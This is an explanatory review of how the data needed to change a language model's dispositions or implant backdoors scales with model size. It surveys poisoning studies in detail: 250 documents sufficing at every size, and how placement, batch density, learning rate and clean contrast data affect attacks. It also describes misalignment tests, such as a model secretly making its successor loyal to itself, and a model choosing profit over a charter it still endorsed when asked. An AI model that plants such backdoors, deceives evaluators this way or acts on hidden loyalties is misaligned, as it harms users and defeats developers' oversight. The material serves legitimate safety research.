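# How the amount of data needed to change a language model's dispositions scales with model size

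## What does it mean to shift a disposition, and how is the data that does it counted?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, called the corpus, adjusting it to make its predictions better. In the process, the model learns ways of acting as well as vocabulary and facts. For example, some models agree with a user who is plainly wrong, while others correct the mistake. In a test scenario about being shut down, some comply and others look for a way around the order. A disposition is a tendency like these that appears across many situations. Developers want to choose their models' dispositions, and one way to do so is to change the corpus.

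Researchers don't yet know how much training data has to change to shift a model's disposition, or whether that amount grows with the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, implanted a behaviour in models of very different sizes with the same 250 documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made a model better behaved by devoting about one per cent of its training text to this, which came to billions of tokens. These results need not conflict, because the teams changed different sorts of behaviour, measured them differently and reported the amount of data in different units. Any comparison has to start with what each team counted.

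### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them slightly after each batch of text.

Most of a language model's training happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when the model learns to predict general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it on example conversations (supervised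 fine-tuning), then usually on pairs of answers in which one is better (preference training). Increasingly, they also have the model produce its own answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning).

Many developers now put a shorter stage, midtraining, between the two. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it followed 500 billion tokens of pretraining and added 50 billion more, with better data and longer passages. Researchers differ on whether midtraining is a separate stage or the end of pretraining. It is convenient for work on dispositions because a team can train an existing base model on added documents without repeating pretraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, define midtraining as training a base model, generally before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on documents that look like pretraining text but contain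 facts, rules or motivations meant to influence later behaviour. These documents are usually synthetic, meaning another model writes them, in this case from a short description of the rule or motivation to be taught. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use this stage to train on documents that discuss the model's specification, the text in which a developer sets out how the model should behave.

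The stages differ enormously in size. Olmo 3, a family of models with fully published training data, used 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, according to its developers' paper, *Olmo 3* (2025). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its post-training at about 45 billion tokens, and gives 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion for the same three stages of SmolLM3, another open model. Midtraining was therefore about a sixtieth the size of pretraining for Olmo 3 and two fifths for SmolLM3, while post-training was less than one per cent for both. In either model, moving a fixed set of documents from pretraining to post-training would raise their share of the stage's data more than a hundredfold.

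### Why corpora grow with models

The usual reference point for corpus size is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data, since a larger model needs more computation per token and so can train on fewer tokens. After training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

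The argument behind the rule is short, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives it in full. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The model's prediction error, the loss, follows approximately

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no amount of scaling removes and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Minimising L for a fixed amount of compute gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Empirically α and β are nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which contains neither the budget nor the size of the model. With α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, the ratio comes out at 20. A compute-optimal corpus therefore holds about 20 tokens per parameter: 12 billion tokens for a model with 600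 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. The constancy of the ratio rests on the measured near-equality of two exponents, and is no law of nature.

Commercial developers often train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter advises, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes that training on ten times the Chinchilla amount or more is common, in explaining why its own small model got seven times. The Olmo 3 team trained a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model on nearly the same corpus, or roughly 840 and 180 tokens per parameter. Corpora do grow with model size over the long run, but the 20-to-1 ratio fits controlled experiments better than commercial models.

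### Dispositions, facts and backdoors

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) calls a disposition a propensity and defines it as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours, as distinct from a capability, which is what a model can do. More capability never makes a model worse at a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency such as caution. Researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour under deliberately varied conditions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, borrow this point from the testing of human traits.

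Language models readily play whatever part a prompt assigns, which raises the question of whether they have stable tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five personas, such as a utilitarian and a corporate one, and scored the values shown by each of the 25 combinations. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for the remaining 21 per cent. So some tendencies persist across prompts, though on this measure the prompt has more influence than the model.

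Tice and colleagues' "alignment prior" offers a definition that suits base models. It is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. On this view, shifting a disposition means changing that distribution, so that the same model under the same prompts takes one kind of action more often and another less.

A disposition differs from a learned fact, but the two are easy to confuse because synthetic documents can convey both. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) builds on earlier findings that such documents change what a model treats as true and that its behaviour follows, but behaviour does not always follow. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional trading charter, then fine-tuned it on examples of the task, a few of which favoured profit over the charter. The model then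 chose profit in most cases where the two conflicted. When asked about the charter in conversation, it still described and endorsed the rules about as readily as a model that followed them. An evaluator who only asked questions would have missed the change, so a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of disposition.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. The model is meant to act normally the rest of the time, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor. To acquire one, a model has to link a rare cue to a response, and little else in the corpus affects that link. A general disposition has to hold without any cue, even where the rest of the corpus implies that AI systems behave differently. The two may therefore need different amounts of data, though only experiments can settle this.

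### How researchers measure the change

The standard measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also test prompts with no trigger and prompts with a similar but different cue, to confirm that only the trigger produces the behaviour. In their largest pretraining runs, the implanted behaviour was a collapse into gibberish, which they measured by perplexity instead of a success rate. Perplexity is a score for how improbable a text is under a language model, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

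For dispositions the comparable figure is the misalignment rate, the percentage of test scenarios in which a model picks the action its evaluators class as misaligned. Tice and colleagues built 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Because models are sensitive to how a question is presented, they put every question in eight formats and reversed the order of the answers in half of them. They wrote no training documents for 1,503 of the questions, to see whether any effect reached situations that the added data had not covered. On the remaining questions their unmodified base model scored 45 per cent, which is closer to the 50 per cent expected from random choice than to a consistent preference for misaligned actions.

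Questions of this type have known weaknesses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and that "what would you do" questions carry no consequences. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how the model predicts an AI assistant would behave. In its research on emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples), OpenAI instead has the model answer open-ended questions and uses a second model to judge what percentage of the answers is misaligned.

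The meaning of "the dose needed" depends on the measure. A successful backdoor raises the attack success rate from near zero to near 100 per cent, so the dose can be defined as the number of documents needed to do that. But a misalignment rate changes gradually, and researchers have to pick a target rate before they can say how much data is enough.

### Three ways to state a dose

The dose is the amount of training data aimed at one behaviour. Researchers measure it as a number of documents, a number of tokens, or a share of all the tokens in the same training stage. For a single model these measures are equivalent, but when corpora differ in size, the same number of documents or tokens makes up a different share of each corpus.

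Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. That is 0.0035 per cent of the compute-optimal corpus for their smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the corpus for their largest. Earlier work on poisoning, such as that of Zhang and colleagues (2024), had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, 0.1 per cent in that case. As the corpus grows, a fixed percentage becomes a very large amount of text. The last row of the table extends the arithmetic to a model ten times the size of the largest one tested.

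| Parameters | Compute-optimal corpus (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | 0.1% share in tokens | 0.1% share in documents of 1,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million | about 155,000 |
| 130 billion | 2.6 trillion | 0.000016% | 2.6 billion | about 1.5 million |

The share also depends on which stage of training it is measured against. Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of synthetic documents into a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, which is 1 per cent. Measured against the 500 billion tokens of pretraining, the same documents would be 0.1 per cent.

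### A constant count or a constant share

Two hypotheses follow from these units. Under the constant-count hypothesis, changing a given behaviour takes a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the model or its corpus. Under the constant-share hypothesis, it takes a fixed fraction of the corpus, because ordinary text dilutes the added documents. A compute-optimal model ten times larger trains on about ten times as much text, so it would need the same number of documents under the first hypothesis and about ten times as many under the second.

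The required dose may also scale at a rate between a constant count and a constant share. If it is proportional to D^γ, where D is again the number of tokens in the corpus, then γ = 0 gives a constant count and γ = 1 gives a constant share. At γ = 0.5, a tenfold larger corpus would need about 3.2 times the dose. If γ is low, developers and saboteurs need only slightly more data to shape a large model than a small one, whereas if γ is near 1, the amount they need grows almost in proportion to the corpus.

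To estimate γ, researchers have to vary the size of the corpus. If they train small and large models on the same number of tokens, a fixed count and a fixed share are the same dose in every run, so the results cannot support one hypothesis over the other. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained their models this way. A comparison between the two Olmo 3 models would have the same problem.

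### A document has no standard length

Counting documents is convenient, but documents vary in length. The nearly 15 million synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues average about 740 tokens. The 230,000 in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* total some 340 million tokens, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Ordinary training documents vary as much. The figures in *OLMoTrace* (2025) for an earlier Olmo model imply averages of about 1,480 tokens per document in pretraining, 420 in midtraining and 940 in post-training.

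The gap widens when a study uses question-and-answer pairs. *Alignment midtraining for animals* prepared similar content as full documents and as such pairs. The documents gave the model 5.12 million relevant tokens to learn from, but the pairs gave it only 0.19 million, because the answers averaged 74 tokens and this kind of training commonly computes the loss only on the answers. A dose of "250 examples" could thus mean 420,000 tokens in one study and under 20,000 in another.

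Token counts are a safer basis than document counts for comparing studies, so when a source gives only documents, it is worth converting them to tokens. Token counts are still imperfect, because different models split the same text into different tokens, and part of each poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' study was ordinary prose that taught the model nothing new. For most prose, though, these discrepancies are small compared with a twentyfold difference in example length.

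## Does a fixed number of documents implant a behaviour whatever the size of the model?

Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Developers gather most pretraining text from the web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can attempt poisoning without access to a developer's systems. Before late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus, which implied that larger models are harder to poison.

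### The earlier assumption of a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed that an attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the corpus and argued that this is realistic. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text before developers copied it. Wikipedia supplies 4.3 per cent of the pretraining data of the early Olmo models whose training code Zhang and colleagues used, so an attacker could reach about 0.27 per cent of the corpus through Wikipedia alone.

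The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried to implant four behaviours. Three were responses to a cue, in which the model would produce gibberish, repeat the text of its prompt, or obey a harmful request. The fourth, which needed no cue, was to favour a chosen product or a false claim whenever a user asked for a comparison. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, every behaviour except obedience to harmful requests was still measurable.

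Zhang and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor, because it was the most potent, to look for the smallest share of poisoned data that works. They lowered the share in tenfold steps to 0.0001 per cent. The effect clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent and above, and 0.01 per cent was about as effective as 0.1 per cent.

Models of all five sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of the full OLMo corpus, because long pretraining runs are expensive. That is roughly 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest, compared with the compute-optimal 20. A share of 0.001 per cent was therefore one million poisoned tokens at every size, so the results are equally consistent with needing a constant share or a constant number of poisoned tokens. One million poisoned tokens had a clear effect, and 100,000 did not. Souly and colleagues later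 found a threshold within that range, but they tested different models and measured them before any post-training.

### Seventy-two models

In a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on a compute-optimal amount of data, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions.

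In that design the model and the corpus grow together, so the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of data to vary the corpus alone. This made eight combinations of model and corpus and, with three doses for each, 24 configurations. Because training runs also differ by chance, the team trained every configuration three times with different random seeds, which fix such things as the starting parameters, for a total of 72 models.

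The comparison works because, at the same point in training, all the models have trained on about the same number of poisoned documents. Halfway through a run with 250 such documents, each model has trained on about 125. By then the 13-billion-parameter model has also processed 130 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the 600-million-parameter model 6 billion. If ordinary text dilutes the poison, the largest model should lag far behind the smallest in learning the behaviour.

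The implanted behaviour was producing gibberish on a cue, which had worked best for Zhang and colleagues. It has a clear target, and researchers can test for it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning, which would have added another training stage to each of the 72 runs.

### Measuring gibberish

The perplexity of a text follows from the probability that the model assigns to each token. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_T for a text of T tokens, then

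perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, and a random string of symbols scores high.

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100 under a separate judge model, meaning that the average token had a probability below 1 per cent. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, once with the cue and once without, and subtracted the score without the cue from the score with it to get the rise that had to exceed 50.

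Without the cue, perplexity stayed between about 10 and 50, depending on the model. A rise of 50 from a starting point of 25 lowers the average token's probability from one in 25 to one in 75, which is enough to visibly damage the text. A cut-off of 100 instead of 50 would have sorted the averages in the same way. With 250 documents, the average rise by the end of training was about 240 or more in the compute-optimal runs, and with 100 documents perplexity never rose.

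### Between 100 and 250 documents at every size

Training on 100 documents did not reliably implant the backdoor in any model, while 250 and 500 worked at all four sizes. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, 100 documents were too few. The largest model's corpus is nearly 22 times as big, so it would have needed more than 2,100 documents if the required share of the corpus were constant, but it needed no more than 250.

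The same figures imply that γ, the exponent that describes how fast the required dose grows with the corpus, is below 0.3. The required dose was above 100 documents for the smallest model and at most 250 for the largest, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 22. The experiment tested only three doses, so it cannot tighten this bound further.

The point at which each model began to fail is more precise evidence. According to Anthropic's description of the training curves, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model after 100 to 200, and the two largest after 100 to 125. The number required seems to have fallen slightly as models grew. Runs with 500 poisoned documents in total failed after nearly the same number as runs with 250, although they had processed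 only half as much ordinary text by then.

The smallest model also learned the behaviour less thoroughly from 250 documents. Its perplexity began to climb only about three quarters of the way through training and ended about 240 above the baseline, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460, and their curves were hard to tell apart. For the smallest model, 250 documents was close to the minimum, although they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's.

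The extra runs on half and double corpora test whether dilution matters when model size is fixed. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on corpora of 6 to 24 billion tokens, and it began producing gibberish at about the same number of poisoned documents each time. The runs also allow a rough comparison of model sizes on similar corpora, since this model's double corpus held 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model's half corpus held 20 billion. In both cases, 250 poisoned documents implanted the backdoor. However, the runs cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes and only the two smallest models.

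### When the same number of documents arrives differently

Full pretraining runs are too expensive for testing many variations, so Souly and colleagues ran further experiments on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots, called checkpoints, from throughout training. They resumed training from checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with poisoned examples mixed in. The new behaviour was a switch from English to German on a cue. A change of language is easy to detect automatically, and the model's general ability hardly affects the measurement.

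They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent by changing how often poisoned batches came up and what fraction of the examples in those batches carried the poison (the density).

At a given density of poisoned examples per batch, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples whether the poisoned batches came close together or had many clean ones between them. Denser batches required more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate parameter updates matters as well as the number of examples. Fifty poisoned examples update the parameters once if they are all in one batch, but ten times if they are spread over ten batches.

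Another Pythia experiment tested whether a model is harder to poison after it has processed more clean text. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original 143,000-batch run and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for all three. The attack succeeded after four batches in every case, although the last checkpoint had processed four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, the attack needed about the same number of batches, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

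Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained about 4,100, sixteen times the number that sufficed in the main experiment. The comparison is inexact because the two behaviours differ, but the gap fits the finding about density. A document count from one experiment applies to another only if the documents reach the model in a similar way.

The backdoor had little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. Pythia continued ordinary English text normally, and its accuracy on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point. However, it sometimes switched language when the input contained something similar to the cue.

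### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could test a wider range of conditions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's online fine-tuning service. They aimed to make the models refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when a cue was present. The training set combined harmless conversations, harmful requests with refusals, and a small number of harmful requests that contained the cue and were followed by compliance.

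For both models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The result was similar when the team taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German on a cue. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 per cent of the largest.

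The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of data, which barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed even when it increased a hundredfold. OpenAI's service lets customers multiply the default learning rate. In the German experiment, lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains the model.

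The order of the data mattered too. In the Llama experiments, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly among the clean ones. When they all came at the end, 100 or more were enough but 20 were not. In that case the number needed did depend on the amount of clean data, and was higher after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that harmless training may move the parameters to a state from which the behaviour is harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, as is common, poisoned examples at the end had no effect because the updates were so small by then. The results for poison at the start are hard to interpret, because by one account 20 examples sufficed and by another the placement was mostly ineffective. Later clean training can gradually remove a backdoor, which complicates any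 test of this kind.

### The fitted curve

Souly and colleagues also condensed their results into equations. They used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through formulas built from a few permitted operations, here addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. They kept formulas that missed the measured success rates by less than 0.01 on average, and preferred the simplest one that contained the dataset size, the number of poisoned samples and the attack success rate (ASR). For Llama the search produced

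ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. The exponent of n is the negative of 0.86^β. With no poisoned samples, 0.86^β equals 1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Every further sample multiplies the exponent by 0.86 and so brings it closer to zero. As it shrinks, n raised to that power approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86 per cent.

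To find the number of samples for 80 per cent success, set ASR to 0.80 and take logarithms:

0.86^β = ln(0.86/0.80) / ln n = 0.0723 / ln n

β = ln(ln n / 0.0723) / 0.151

The table compares the result with what a constant share would have required, starting from the same 30 samples.

| Dataset size n | Poisoned samples for 80% success, fitted curve | Poisoned samples if the share had to stay constant |
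|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | about 32 | 300 |
| 100,000 | about 34 | 3,000 |

The number of samples needed depends on the dataset size n only through ln(ln n), which grows extremely slowly. Squaring n doubles ln n, which adds ln 2/0.151, or between four and five samples, whatever the starting size. If the growth from 30 to 34 samples is written as a power of n, the exponent γ over this range is about 0.02. The corresponding equation for Pythia does not include the dataset size.

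Souly and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact form of the equation. Many functions look alike over the range they tested, and small changes in the data, such as leaving out a few runs, can lead the search to a different equation. The result also depends on which mathematical operations the search may use. Their procedure favoured formulas that include n, the dataset size, so the presence of n in the Llama equation is weak evidence that dataset size has any effect.

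The measurements support the warning. In one Llama model trained on 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000, the backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, ten percentage points above the fitted curve's maximum. For the German experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, the published equation is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). It predicts that about 32 poisoned samples are needed at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the difference, because a base of 0.94 instead of 0.9 gives 54 and 63. The equations summarise fairly well how weakly the number of poisoned samples needed depends on dataset size between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but they are a poor basis for predicting that number in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

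### Clean data can also strengthen the effect

Ordinary data can help the attacker in fine-tuning, though both hypotheses treat it as either irrelevant or a hindrance. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt carried a cue. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists without the cue, written by the unmodified model, the rate of German answers rose to 72 per cent on prompts with the cue and stayed at zero on prompts without it.

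The effect grew as the poisoned share fell from 100 per cent to under 5. Longer training does not explain this, since training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. The model seems to learn that the trait goes with the cue by comparing poisoned examples with clean ones of the same kind. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30 per cent of them poisoned and vanished when all were.

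Models still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to pick up the behaviour reliably. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained models on outdated bird names, which can lead a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, took on this persona in 77 per cent of its answers to prompts with the cue. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in 8 per cent.

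These results qualify Souly and colleagues' finding without contradicting it. All their fine-tuning sets included harmful requests without the cue, which the model was trained to refuse, so even the smallest set contained the contrast between requests with and without the cue. A pretraining corpus also contains vast amounts of text without the cue. Once the contrast is present, adding more clean data may have little effect. A laboratory that tests a suspicious set of examples in isolation removes the contrast, and could therefore mistake a dangerous number of examples for a harmless one.

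### Larger corpora and larger models

The largest corpus in the main experiment is small by the standards of current models. *Gaperon* (2025) tested a more realistic scale, training French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens each. The training data deliberately included two harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or to German, using poisoned text supplied by the UK AI Security Institute. Each backdoor had 25,600 examples, and each example appeared once in training.

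On 1,000 test documents, the backdoors worked about 90 per cent of the time in the smallest model, 98 to 99 per cent in the middle one and 99 per cent in the largest. So a model can learn a simple backdoor from a corpus of trillions of tokens, and again the larger models learned it at least as well as the small one. But the developers used about a hundred times as many documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, and did not test a smaller number.

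The result also does not show whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus determines success. The shares *Gaperon* reports imply that the examples were about 2,000 tokens long, which puts each backdoor at 0.00125 to 0.0025 per cent of the corpus. In Souly and colleagues' smallest compute-optimal runs, backdoors failed at 0.0014 per cent and worked at 0.0035 per cent. If the required share is constant, the Gaperon backdoors could therefore have been near the threshold, whereas if the required number is constant, they should have worked easily.

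In Souly and colleagues' study, the model and the corpus always grew together above 2 billion parameters, so the controls don't separate their effects at those sizes. If larger models learn a rare pattern from fewer examples, that could offset some of the dilution by the larger corpus, and the number of documents needed would look constant even though both factors mattered. Souly and colleagues consider this possible and cite earlier evidence that larger models are easier to poison. A developer who scales both at once only needs to know the net effect. But if a developer trains a small model on a very large corpus, as many companies now do, the two effects would no longer cancel, and the number needed could be higher than 250.

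The behaviours were also simple. Gibberish and a change of language are easy to specify, and a short cue triggers them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that the earlier pretraining studies tested only what a chatbot writes, not the actions of an agent. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to more complex behaviours or to larger models. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens is about 23 times the largest one in the main experiment, an increase proportionally as large as the whole range that Souly and colleagues covered.

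## Why would the count matter more than the share?

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked in both the smallest model and the largest, which trained on nearly 22 times as much ordinary text. The extra text must have done little to stop the largest model from learning from those documents or to erase the effect afterwards.

### Each document adds its own push

For each text in a training batch, software computes the text's gradient, the direction of the small parameter change that would most improve the model's prediction of that text. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short distance along the average. If the learning rate is η and the batch holds B texts, a poisoned document with gradient g moves the parameters by roughly ηg/B. Over a whole run, N such documents move them by about Nηg/B, as long as g stays similar. The size of the corpus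 does not appear in this expression. Clean batches between poisoned ones also move the parameters, but they cancel the effect of the poisoned ones only if they push in the opposite direction.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this build-up in a real training run. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using the developers' own data in the original order and replacing only 0.135 per cent of the tokens. The replacements were 7,814 documents of their choosing, some used more than once. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and the team flipped a coin to decide which of the two to train on. A single exposure made each token of a document about 2 per cent more probable on average. For scientific papers inserted between one and 32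 times, the gain in log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures.

Memorising a document is different from acquiring a behaviour, and simple addition doesn't explain all of Souly and colleagues' results. They needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them, so they suspected that the number of separate gradient steps matters too. This is plausible because the gradients in a batch all start from the same parameters and so correct the same error, whereas each successive step starts from the result of the last. When 250 documents are scattered through billions of tokens, two of them rarely land in the same batch, so the number of documents is nearly the same as the number of steps that include one.

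Addition also predicts the effect of the learning rate only roughly. If pushes simply add up, halving the learning rate should double the number of examples needed. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on ordinary text and found this relationship at low learning rates, where the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to the rate. But in Souly and colleagues' German experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, a learning rate 16 times lower required only 4.5 times as many poisoned examples.

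### Ordinary text does not contradict a rare cue

A learned behaviour can also fade because training on later text moves the parameters back. How much it fades this way depends on whether the rest of the corpus is related to the behaviour.

A model that learned purely by counting would predict what follows a cue by looking up every training document that contains the cue. If only the poisoned documents contain it, the model would predict gibberish whether the corpus holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The share matters when a developer wants to change something the corpus already covers, such as how the model expects AI systems to behave. If M documents show AI systems behaving one way and the developer adds N that show another, the new documents make up N/(N+M) of the evidence on that subject. M grows with the corpus, so N has to grow too, or the fraction falls. This share of the text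 on the same subject can be far higher than the share of the whole corpus.

Real models don't count documents, but Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a related result for models that minimise a loss. Suppose a share ε of the training data is poisoned, and let θ₀ be the parameters that are best for clean data alone. If ε is small, the best parameters for the mixture are approximately

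θ = θ₀ − εH⁻¹g

Here g is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients at θ₀, and H measures how steeply the loss on clean data rises as the parameters move away from θ₀. The result depends on ε and not on the number of poisoned documents, because the model settles where the gradients from the poisoned and clean data cancel, and adding more text in the same proportions doesn't move that point.

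The proof assumes that the loss on clean data rises in every direction. A backdoor nearly breaks this assumption. If clean text never contains the cue, parameters that affect only the response to the cue can change without worsening predictions on clean text. H is then nearly zero in that direction and almost nothing balances the poison, so every further poisoned document can add to the effect, however small its share. Halder and colleagues do not study backdoors, so this last step is an inference from their formula.

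Halder and colleagues' own experiments had no cue. They pretrained models on corpora with a fraction of the tokens corrupted, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poisoned share. The exponent was not a whole number, which smooth theories of the kind above cannot produce, and they attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. The result fits the idea that effects without a cue depend on the share, but it is weak evidence because each poisoned model was compared with a clean one trained on the same number of tokens, which cannot separate share from count. The exponent also changed with model size and over the course of training.

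One result from Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments supports the distinction more directly. When the team continued training on clean text, the model soon stopped switching to German after phrases that merely resembled the cue, while its response to the real cue faded slowly. Ordinary English text is full of unusual phrases followed by more English, so training on it may correct the over-broad reaction without affecting the response to the real cue, which the text never contains.

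### Larger models lose rare examples more slowly

Even without contradictory text, a model with limited capacity can lose what it learned from a rare example because it reuses the same parameters for something common. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. Their analysis predicts that a network with room for only some features keeps the most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is how much it helps with a task multiplied by how often that task appears. A narrow network may therefore fail to learn a rare task from the mixture, even if it could learn that task when trained on it alone.

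To see how networks forget a rare task, Huang and colleagues withheld one for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task from each of these batches but forgot nearly all of it before the next, which they call an "update-and-forget loop", while wide networks retained enough to build on what they had learned.

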